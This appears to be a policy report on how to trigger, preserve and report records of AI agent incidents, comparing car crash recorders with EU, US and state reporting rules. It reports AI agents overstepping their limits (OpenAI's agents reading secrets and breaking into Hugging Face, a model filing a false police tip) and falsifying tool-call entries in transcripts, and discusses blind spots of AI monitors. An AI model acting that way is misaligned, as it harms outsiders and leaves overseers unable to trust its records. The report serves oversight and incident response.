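These reporting thresholds do not match the recorder's triggers. If a car using driver assistance hits a pedestrian, the manufacturer must report the crash, even though the recorder may not have saved anything. The 30-second reporting window is also longer than the 5 seconds the recorder saves now or the 20 it will save in the future. The mismatch matters most for ordinary cars with driver assistance, because companies that run driverless cars usually have their own detailed sensor data.

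### What the crash reports leave out

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and credits the reports with informing numerous investigations. They are much less useful for comparing manufacturers. The number of crashes a company reports, *N*, depends on three things:

*N = m × c × p*

Here *m* is the distance a company's cars travel with automation on, *c* is the rate of reportable crashes per mile, and *p* is the share of those crashes that the company learns about. Only *c* measures safety, but the reports do not include *m*, and *p* varies greatly. Suppose two companies' cars travel the same distance and each company has 100 reportable crashes. One company receives automatic data from its cars and learns of 90, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 20. The company with better monitoring will appear more than four times as dangerous.

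NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this and other faults. Several reports may describe the same crash, and companies have sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving or the reverse. First reports are often incomplete, and companies don't have to seek the missing details.

Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance show that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash promptly. Consumer Reports (2026), citing the NTSB's investigation, reports that Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the programme to send crash data. Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later when NTSB investigators called. A five-day reporting deadline achieves little if it starts only when the manufacturer learns of the crash a month later.

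Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance to have a duty to identify and report crashes. Manufacturers would then no longer benefit from not looking for crashes, but the rule might also discourage them from building the data connection. A minimum standard for crash notification would avoid that problem but cost more. NHTSA kept its definition and replied that notice can already come from any source, which is true but does not make a company search for crashes.

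Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. These fields are among the most useful for working out the cause. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from such redacted records.

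NHTSA also decided against requiring near-miss reports, mileage data or independent verification. It regards the crash reports as an early warning of where to investigate, and argues that verification would slow them down. This is a reasonable defence of quick, rough reports, but without the missing information nobody can use them alone to judge whether one system is safer than another.

### A common core for agents

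A similar specification for AI agents could require each consequential action to be logged with a few fields, such as the model's version, the tool call, the result or error, and whether a person approved the action. Investigators could then compare payments made by different companies' agents, which is difficult when every toolkit has its own format. A timestamped record of each time control passes between an agent and a person would be a close equivalent of the log of who was driving.

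Several details of the car rules are worth copying. A compulsory format for optional fields would let developers add data that others can still read. A field that marks a file as incomplete would help investigators notice gaps like those in OpenAI's transcripts. Developers could also imitate the crash test by shutting down an agent's server during a task and checking that the record survives.

It is harder to choose which fields to record for agents than for cars. Engineers know that speed and braking matter in almost every car crash, but an agent can fail because of a sentence in an email or a note in its memory. In the furniture maker's case, a record containing only the payment, the amount and the model's version would be easy to compare with others but would not reveal the scaffolding fault.

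Fixed time windows also work poorly for agents. A five-second window before the furniture maker's payment order would miss the register's time-out. An agent can wait hours for a person's approval between two steps. Saving the whole task, or a set number of steps before the action, would be more reliable than saving a fixed number of seconds.

Car rules can also take a long time to correct. Congress ordered the study of the five-second window in 2015, and the longer window will not be required in all new recorder-equipped cars until the 2030s. Agents change much faster than cars, so a legal list of fields should probably be short and easy to amend, and the fuller record should be kept too, for failures nobody predicted.

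## What should trigger the preservation of an agent's records?

No single measurement can identify every AI agent incident, so a company needs several preservation triggers, each catching incidents that the others miss. A car's event data recorder can use a sudden change in speed as its trigger because almost every collision between cars produces one. But a payment to a fraudster, a deleted database and a false police tip have little in common that software could measure.

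### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or complaint | A supplier asks why its money has not arrived | Works for causes nobody predicted | Often comes after the records have expired |
| Crossed boundary | An agent tries a password it has no permission to use | Fast and cheap | Harm within the agent's permissions |
| High-stakes action | A payment, a deletion, an email to a customer | Works even when nothing looks wrong | Harm that builds up through minor actions |
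| Human override or shutdown | An employee stops a run halfway | Uses a person's knowledge of the task | Runs that nobody is watching |
| Classifier's flag | A second AI model marks a reasoning trace as suspicious | Can take account of meaning | Types of incident missing from its training |
| Pattern across agents | Forty firms' agents pay the same new account | Finds problems that no single run reveals | Needs data from many runs, often at many companies |
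| Random sample | One run in every hundred, whatever happened in it | No bias towards known problems | Rare events |

The timber supplier would notice that its money was missing, regardless of what had gone wrong inside the furniture maker's agent. But complaints tend to arrive late, and a person who receives a strange message may not know that an agent sent it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to give affected outsiders a channel for reporting control incidents. Ideally, a complaint through that channel would automatically trigger the preservation of the relevant records. Otherwise the records may expire while the complaint waits in a customer-service inbox.

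Boundary triggers are much faster because software outside the model can compare a request with a list of permitted sites or accounts without interpreting the agent's text. The three agencies recommend limiting agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. That gateway would be a good place for a trigger. A refused request is worth preserving because it may be a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere.

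These triggers work only if someone has set the right boundary. The furniture maker told its agent to pay only listed accounts, but its bank accepted payments to any account, so no software refused the payment. Agents also hit boundaries for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends judging severity by what a model could have accessed as well as what it did. A company might therefore keep the full record of a run after a refused login to the payroll system, but only a summary after a refused login to a library of product photos.

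A rule that preserved every run with a payment would have saved the furniture maker's record without anyone having to suspect a problem. But that agent's whole job is paying invoices, so the firm would keep nearly every run. Combining signals can narrow the rule. Suppose an office assistant makes a payment in 5% of its runs and has a failed lookup in 0.5%. If the two are unrelated, both occur in about one run in 4,000. A payment that follows a failed lookup is also more likely to be wrong than an ordinary payment.

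An agent's records should be preserved whenever a person stops it. The reason for stopping may be trivial, but keeping the records takes few resources. The stop button should pause the agent and copy its state before shutting it down, because shutdown can erase temporary files and the contents of memory. This trigger doesn't help when an agent works unattended overnight, or when a person approves a bad action instead of stopping it.

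A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as "possible fraud" or "ordinary request". When applied to an agent's reasoning trace, it can detect a plan to break a rule before the agent acts. But its mistakes are concentrated in certain types of incident, so a 90% detection rate might mean that it always misses one type in ten and catches the rest. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

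*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies warned against relying on AI monitors alone. The article also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests because of the volume of data.

Some serious risks may become visible only when a system looks at several interactions together, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives as a reason for monitoring across interactions. For instance, a fraudster might collect €40 from each of forty firms without exceeding any firm's payment limit. The records of the early runs may have expired before the pattern appears. If the payments come one a day, the first record is more than five weeks old by the fortieth payment.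 A company could keep a short index of times, tools and recipients for much longer than the full records. The index would show which runs belong together, but not what happened in them.

Random sampling can find problems that nobody thought to define, and it gives a fair estimate of how often they occur. A 1% sample of a million daily runs contains about ten examples a day of a fault that affects one run in 1,000. But if only ten of the million runs involve a serious problem, the sample includes one of them about every ten days, and someone still has to recognise it among the 100,000 runs sampled in that time.

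Samples of ordinary runs also let investigators compare a failure with normal behavior. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, warns against logging only errors because reconstructing the full sequence requires the successful steps too. For example, an error log would have omitted the furniture maker's payment because the bank accepted it.

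### A million runs a day

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of which involve a serious incident. Its triggers together catch 90% of the serious runs and give a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. The number of runs they flag each day is

*10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009*

Only nine of the 1,009 flagged runs (0.9%) are serious. There are about 100,000 times as many ordinary runs as serious ones, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces far more false alarms than real incidents.

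This hardly matters for preservation, because the flagged runs take up little space. If each record takes up 5 megabytes, they need about 5 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping all million runs would take roughly a thousand times as much.

If the developer reported every flagged run, it would send about 368,000 reports a year, 38 times the number of crash reports and updates that NHTSA expects from the car industry. Officials would have to read about 111 false reports for each real one, and they would probably stop reading them carefully.

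A second review can separate the two. Suppose a reviewer, either a person or a more capable model with access to more evidence, confirms 95% of the serious cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms:

| Stage | Serious runs | Other runs | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the trigger | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the review | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

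The developer now has about 19 cases a day to consider reporting, and nearly half are real. A trigger alone would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 to achieve the same result. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the trigger's. If both rely on the same reasoning trace, one misleading sentence could cause both to make the same mistake. A reviewer who checks the payment against the bank's records is more useful than one who reads the trace again.

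### Why the two thresholds should differ

A company should act on a suspicion when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a run is serious, *b* the benefit of acting if it is, and *c* the cost of acting if it is not. The company should act when *pb > (1 − p)c*, which means

*p > c / (b + c)*

Suppose keeping a harmless record costs $1 in storage and privacy risk, while having the record of a serious incident is worth $10,000. The company should then preserve the record of any run with more than about a 0.01% chance of being serious. Suppose also that a false report costs $500 in staff time at the company and the regulator, while a correct report is worth $10,000. The company should then report any run with more than about a 5% chance of being serious.

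Flagged runs, at 0.9%, fall between the two thresholds, so the developer should keep their records but not yet report the runs. After review, the confirmed cases are well above 5%. About one in a million unflagged runs is serious, so the developer can let the records of unflagged runs expire.

The dollar figures are invented, but the two thresholds will differ whenever a false report costs much more than keeping an unnecessary file. Preservation is also easier to reverse than a report, since withdrawing a mistaken accusation does not make a regulator forget it.

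Some events need a lower reporting threshold. If a correct warning could save lives and is worth $10 million, the same formula puts the threshold at 0.005%, so the company should warn people at the first alarm.

Storage is cheap enough that the preservation threshold could be lower still. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of serious runs with a 2% false alarm rate. The developer would preserve about 20,000 runs a day, or 2% of the total. It probably couldn't review them all carefully, but it could review the 1,000 most suspicious and keep the rest in case a complaint arrives later.

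### How long to keep the other runs

Triggers miss some incidents, and people may discover those days or months afterwards. The company's retention window determines how many of the records still exist. If the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *μ* days, the share of cases discovered too late for a window of *W* days is

*e^(−W/μ)*

An exponential delay means that the chance of discovery on any given day is the same, however long the incident has already gone unnoticed. With a mean of 20 days, the losses are:

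| Retention window | Cases discovered too late |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 70% |
| 14 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 22% |
| 90 days | 1.1% |
| 180 days | 0.01% |

Tripling the window from 30 to 90 days triples the storage and cuts the losses by about 95%.

Real delays probably vary more than the simple formula assumes, because some incidents are obvious at once and others stay hidden. Suppose 90% of cases have a mean delay of 10 days and the other 10% a mean of 110. The overall mean is still 20 days, but a 30-day window loses 12% of cases and a 90-day window loses 4.4%, four times as many as the simple formula predicts for 90 days. A 180-day window would still lose about 2%. Anthropic discovered the April intrusions and the false police tip late, which is a reason to take the slow cases seriously.

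A company can also underestimate the delay if it measures only from the records it still has. With exponential delays, a mean of 20 days and a 30-day window, the cases it can still examine have an average delay of only 11.4 days. If it put that figure into the formula, it would expect to lose 7% of cases when it was losing 22%. To avoid this, it should also count complaints about runs whose records are already gone.

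Triggers and retention windows work best together. If automatic triggers immediately save the records of 90% of serious runs, a 30-day window loses 22% of the remaining tenth, or 2.2% of the total. For a developer with ten serious runs a day, that is about 81 lost records a year, compared with 814 with the window alone. The loss would be somewhat higher if the incidents that triggers miss also take people longest to notice.

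### Saving what came before

A trigger usually fires after the decision that investigators most want to understand. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an essay, proposes a recorder with four levels of detail. The recorder normally stores a summary, but switches to full detail for the next few steps when a checking program detects a possible safety violation. For the furniture maker's payment, this recorder would keep only a summary of the failed register lookup.

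The essay offers a partial solution to this for the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Storing them would take gigabytes, but a developer can recalculate them later from the exact input, the model and its random settings. Small differences between computer chips can spoil the result. Recalculation also can't recover an input that was never stored, such as an error message, so the inputs themselves need a buffer.

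The simplest buffer writes every step of every run to temporary storage. When a run ends, the system checks the full record against all the triggers, then either moves it to longer-term storage or lets it expire on schedule. Software engineers call this tail sampling. If the developer's million daily runs last an hour on average and take up 5 megabytes each, about 42,000 are in progress at any moment. They need roughly 208 gigabytes of temporary space, a modest amount for a company of that size.

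Some agents work for weeks, so their runs have no convenient end at which to check for triggers. The software can instead check at regular intervals and after each high-stakes action. A trigger should preserve the record of the whole task so far, including any text the scaffolding has since dropped or summarised.

The buffer needs to be on a separate computer. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave an agent access to a computer, and the agent's changes made the computer unusable. If the only log had been on that machine, the agent could have destroyed the evidence without trying to hide anything. A sudden end to an agent's log should therefore be enough to trigger preservation.

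### Linked agents and outside companies

The run that sets off a trigger may not contain the cause of the problem. Another agent may have sent it a bad instruction, or an earlier run may have left a false note in its memory. The software should therefore also preserve the records of any run that started the flagged run, received work from it, exchanged messages with it or wrote to memory that it read. Trace IDs make most of these links easy to follow. Informal channels, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised, are harder to find. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to map and restrict such channels in advance.

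Following every link quickly becomes impractical. If each run connects to five others that are not already in the set, going one step out preserves 6 runs, two steps 31 and three steps 156. With 1,009 flagged runs a day, going three steps out could preserve about 157,000 runs, nearly 16% of the total. It would be more sensible to save directly linked runs automatically and go further only after a reviewer finds a reason.

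Records held by outside companies are harder to preserve. OpenAI tells customers that data an agent sends to a third-party tool server is covered by the retention policy of the company running that server. Even if OpenAI preserves its copy of the furniture maker's run, the accounting-software company still deletes the register's error log after seven days.

An automatic preservation request could help. It would identify the run or transaction, give the relevant times and specify how long the recipient should keep its records, say, 90 days. The recipient would not have to hand anything over or even learn what had gone wrong. In US criminal investigations, a government agency can similarly require communications providers to preserve existing records for 90 days while it seeks legal authority to obtain them. The furniture maker has no such power over its suppliers, so its contracts would need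 to require them to comply with these requests. Even then, a request could not recover information that a supplier never recorded.

### What companies keep now

Large developers usually keep records for up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. When business customers delete conversations, Anthropic removes them from its storage within 30 days. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service also kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). Anthropic cut its default limit from 90 days to 30. In the 20-day example, that change would raise the share of records lost from about 1% to 22%.

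Different parts of the same run can have very different lifetimes:

| Data | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI: saved data from its agents interface | Until deletion |
| OpenAI: temporary files in a hosted container, the isolated space where an agent's code runs | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it |
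| OpenAI: compliance logs for large customers | 30 days, so customers must download them to keep them longer |
| Anthropic: inputs and outputs that its safety classifiers flag | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: safety classifiers' scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic's longer retention periods are an example of event-triggered preservation, and they also apply to flagged coding sessions on its consumer plans. OpenAI has a similar option, called Safety Retention, for some customers who normally have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store their prompts or responses. With notice, it can withdraw zero data retention for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then keep only the content that its classifiers flag.

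These flags are meant to catch breaches of the companies' usage policies, such as requests for help with fraud. The furniture maker did not breach those policies. Its agent paid what looked like an ordinary invoice, so a misuse classifier would have been unlikely to flag the run. The longer retention that developers already provide would therefore miss many of the agents' own mistakes.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule from June 2026 under which the company kept all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform. It would then delete them automatically unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. Business customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

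OpenAI had meanwhile announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions while the data stays in customer-controlled storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal. This signal could trigger preservation when a pattern of misuse appears, without a central archive. However, if the customer holds the only full copy of the records, the signal helps investigators only if it also stops the customer's system from deleting that copy.

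Deployers choose how long to keep the logs on their servers. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If a firm classifies the model's exact inputs as debugging data, the 20-day example implies that it would lose them in 50% to 70% of cases, even if it kept the record of the payment for seven years.

### What the US government recommends

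The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, although the agencies note that they may also apply to deployers. The fifth of the ten is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the sixth is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, presents them in that order. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September executive order made the federal government's official name for AI.)

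Preserving evidence first is better than wiping a machine as soon as something goes wrong, but a company should not let an agent continue to do damage while staff copy files. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in the hours between an alert and the first shutdowns. Freezing an agent resolves most of this conflict because it stops the activity and leaves the memory and files in place to copy. If freezing takes time, it is safer to cut off the agent's network access and passwords first.

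The agencies recommend three preparations that would make preservation more reliable: setting indicators and severity scores for incidents and near misses, writing a policy that links defined scenarios to automatic responses, and practising the response. A company could make preserving the run and its direct links one of those automatic responses. However, the agencies list a method for scoring severity as an area for future work, so companies have no common scale on which to set a threshold.

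The Department of Justice (2026) added some pressure to keep records when it issued guidance on 3 December for prosecutors evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed and what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and third parties, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also examine whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

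The DOJ guidance gives companies a reason to invest in triggers. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can count strongly in a company's favour. The guidance creates no new legal duty and does not prescribe how to keep records. It will probably influence large companies with compliance departments most. A small company, such as a furniture maker with one office manager, is more likely to keep whatever records its software saves by default.

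### Who sets and tests the thresholds?

The deployer usually knows best which actions matter. A furniture maker that deploys an agent can tell that a payment to an unlisted account is suspicious, while the model's developer sees only an account number. But the developer is better placed to find patterns across thousands of customers and to know when a new model behaves differently. Developers could reasonably supply default triggers, and deployers could add their own. Regulators could require a short list of basic triggers, such as confirmed harm and emergency shutdowns, without setting numerical limits for every type of task.

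Both companies have reasons to choose poor triggers, because alarms take up staff time and a saved record may later become evidence against the company that saved it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent auditors, who could test the triggers without facing either problem.

The most direct way to test the triggers is to plant incidents without telling the monitoring staff. If the triggers catch 90 of 100, the true detection rate for incidents of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. Real incidents may be stranger than the planted ones, so auditors should also review a random sample of unflagged runs. False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary runs are plentiful. One hundred false alarms in 100,000 ordinary runs would put the false alarm rate between about 0.08% and 0.12%.

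Testing should cover the whole process, since a trigger can fire correctly and still leave investigators without the records they need. An auditor could plant an incorrect payment, wait until the normal retention window has passed, and then ask for the exact input, the tool results, the linked runs and the suppliers' logs. Any missing records would show which settings or contracts need to change.

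A cautious company would repeat the tests after each major update to the model or the scaffolding, and keep records of every run for longer than usual until it has the new results. It should also log each change to a trigger, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. If a record is missing, investigators can check whether the trigger failed or someone had raised its threshold.

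## Which agent incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

No law in force in December 2026 requires companies to report every serious incident involving an AI agent. The EU and California require developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary guidance and a White House demand with no stated penalty.

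These rules differ mainly in what triggers a report. The EU and state laws mostly look at the harm an incident caused, while the federal guidance looks at what the agent did, whether or not it hurt anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses, and notes that by July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is.

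| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Near misses | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure and some widespread breaches | No | Not testing before release |
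| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Only as background to a serious incident | Unsettled |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Rarely | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |
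| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Rarely | Much as in California |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents, to NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| White House statement of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | All AI companies, to the government, those affected and the public | "Immediately" | Not stated | Yes, judging by the incidents that prompted it |

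### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

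Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the furniture maker's agent were a high-risk system, the firm would have to keep its scaffolding log for at least six months, but the accounting-software company could still delete its server log after seven days.

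The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 73, on serious incidents, covers the same systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

The Act's six-month retention window is fixed, and no general rule extends it after an incident. The nearest equivalent is in Article 73. Until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act allows an incomplete initial report, so a provider that needs to make changes quickly can send a short notice first.

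A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

### The EU code of practice

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

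The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

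The initial report can be brief. Later reports should describe the chain of events, the root cause and related patterns, including data on near misses. The developer must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years, compared with six months for ordinary logs.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

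- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

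A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries describe risks in general and do not replace incident reports.

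*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. It concludes that no agent's escape from its developer's controls has yet clearly met that definition.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable incidents to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later replaced this definition with a narrower one, close to California's. Companies can now use much the same test in both states, but it leaves out many events that might be early signs of more serious incidents.

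### Asian rules

Asian governments have so far emphasized preparing for incidents more than setting deadlines for reporting them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but the Act itself sets no deadline for reporting one. Guidance from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable and recommends judging AI systems partly on whether people can observe and contain them.

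China is extending its four-phase emergency response framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that the specific mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development.

### Control incidents and near misses

The US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have written the definition that best fits agents. They define a control incident by what the agent does without instruction, whether or not it causes harm. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use. The agencies' examples include making unauthorised payments, operating physical equipment without permission, contacting outsiders and exploiting a mistake in a system's configuration.

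The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit. Implicit limits matter because nobody can write down every prohibition. Anthropic instructed the model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip not to take destructive actions, but did not prohibit it from submitting forms. A rule against inventing evidence in a murder case is surely implicit. However, two companies may disagree about what an operator implied or which actions are significant.

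A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the furniture maker's bank had refused the payment, the event would have been a near miss, and the firm could have found the same scaffolding fault without losing €8,460.

Neither a prompt injection nor an intentional backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a secret signal, can be the primary cause of a control incident, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions like any other instructions. This follows from their distinction between control incidents, which have an AI system as their source, and cybersecurity incidents, which have a computer system or its information as their target. Hoefer describes cybersecurity incidents as cases where someone is trying to make the system misbehave, and control incidents as cases where nobody told it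 to.

The distinction is useful for statistics because, if every successful injection counted as a control incident, one busy attacker could double the total even if agents behaved no differently on their own. The remedies also differ, since a company can block an attacker's messages but may need to retrain a model that breaks rules unprompted.

It would be safer to require companies to report an incident whether or not an attacker seems to have caused it, and to classify it later. A company often cannot tell in the first few days whether hidden text influenced its agent, and one that wants to avoid reporting a control incident has an incentive to blame an attacker. An event can also have both causes. For example, an agent might follow an injected order to copy a file and then switch off its own log without being told to. The attacker would have caused the first action, but the second could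 still be a control incident.

### What the White House has asked for

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Ten days later, the White House took a harder line. The leaders of the president's AI task force issued a statement to the whole industry in response to Anthropic's disclosure to the government of the visa applications and other incidents.

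*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text of the mandate, which requires companies to disclose incidents immediately, remedy the harm and work with those affected to prevent a repeat. The mandate calls this process "not optional", but it does not define an incident, cite a statute or specify a penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. President Trump has called September's accord "morally binding", which does not make it legally binding.

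Companies still have practical reasons to comply. Emil Michael, the defence official responsible for designing the reporting system, has threatened to use executive powers such as export controls against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer that sells its models abroad would take that seriously, but would learn little from the threat about which events to report.

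The details may come in 2027. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February. Michael discussed progress towards national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, but THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) found no new rule on who must report, what triggers a report or when it is due.

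It is also unclear how independent the recipients will be. According to an Associated Press report in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House had informally brought staff at NIST's AI centre, which co-wrote the guidance, under one of its own offices. Developers might hesitate to send an agency a candid account of a failure if they expected political officials to read it first.

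Other federal rules cover only some agent incidents. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour exposed no data and harmed no investor or consumer.

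A binding federal rule could take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule, which was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

### The Hugging Face incident under each rule

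OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. If each deadline had run from that day, the first reports would have been due on these dates:

| Rule | First report due | Did the rule cover the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| White House statement | Immediately | It would now, but the statement came in October |
| New York and Illinois | 23 July | Not in force, and the definition is narrow |
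| EU code of practice | 25 July | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | 4 August | No, according to state officials |

California's decision is easy to understand because the agents killed and injured nobody, and nothing suggests they came close to causing $1 billion in damage. The best argument for a report relies on the fourth kind of critical safety incident, deception of the developer. Outside investigators found falsified tool-call entries in some transcripts, and the test was not designed to provoke deception. But the state would also need evidence that this behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

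OpenAI notified the EU, but Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report at all, because the break-in caused none of the harms the Act lists, except perhaps serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. The investigation may show how much weight the AI Office gives them.

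The break-in clearly fits the federal definition of a control incident, but the definition would have applied much earlier. Some agents were already reaching the internet by 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. A report at that stage would have described the incident before it harmed any outsider, when a warning is most useful.

But a rule based on this definition might not have produced a report. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the activity in June and advised that there was no need to stop the test. People who see no reason to stop an agent are unlikely to notify a government about it. Severity scores set in advance would make the decision depend less on the judgement of whoever is on call.

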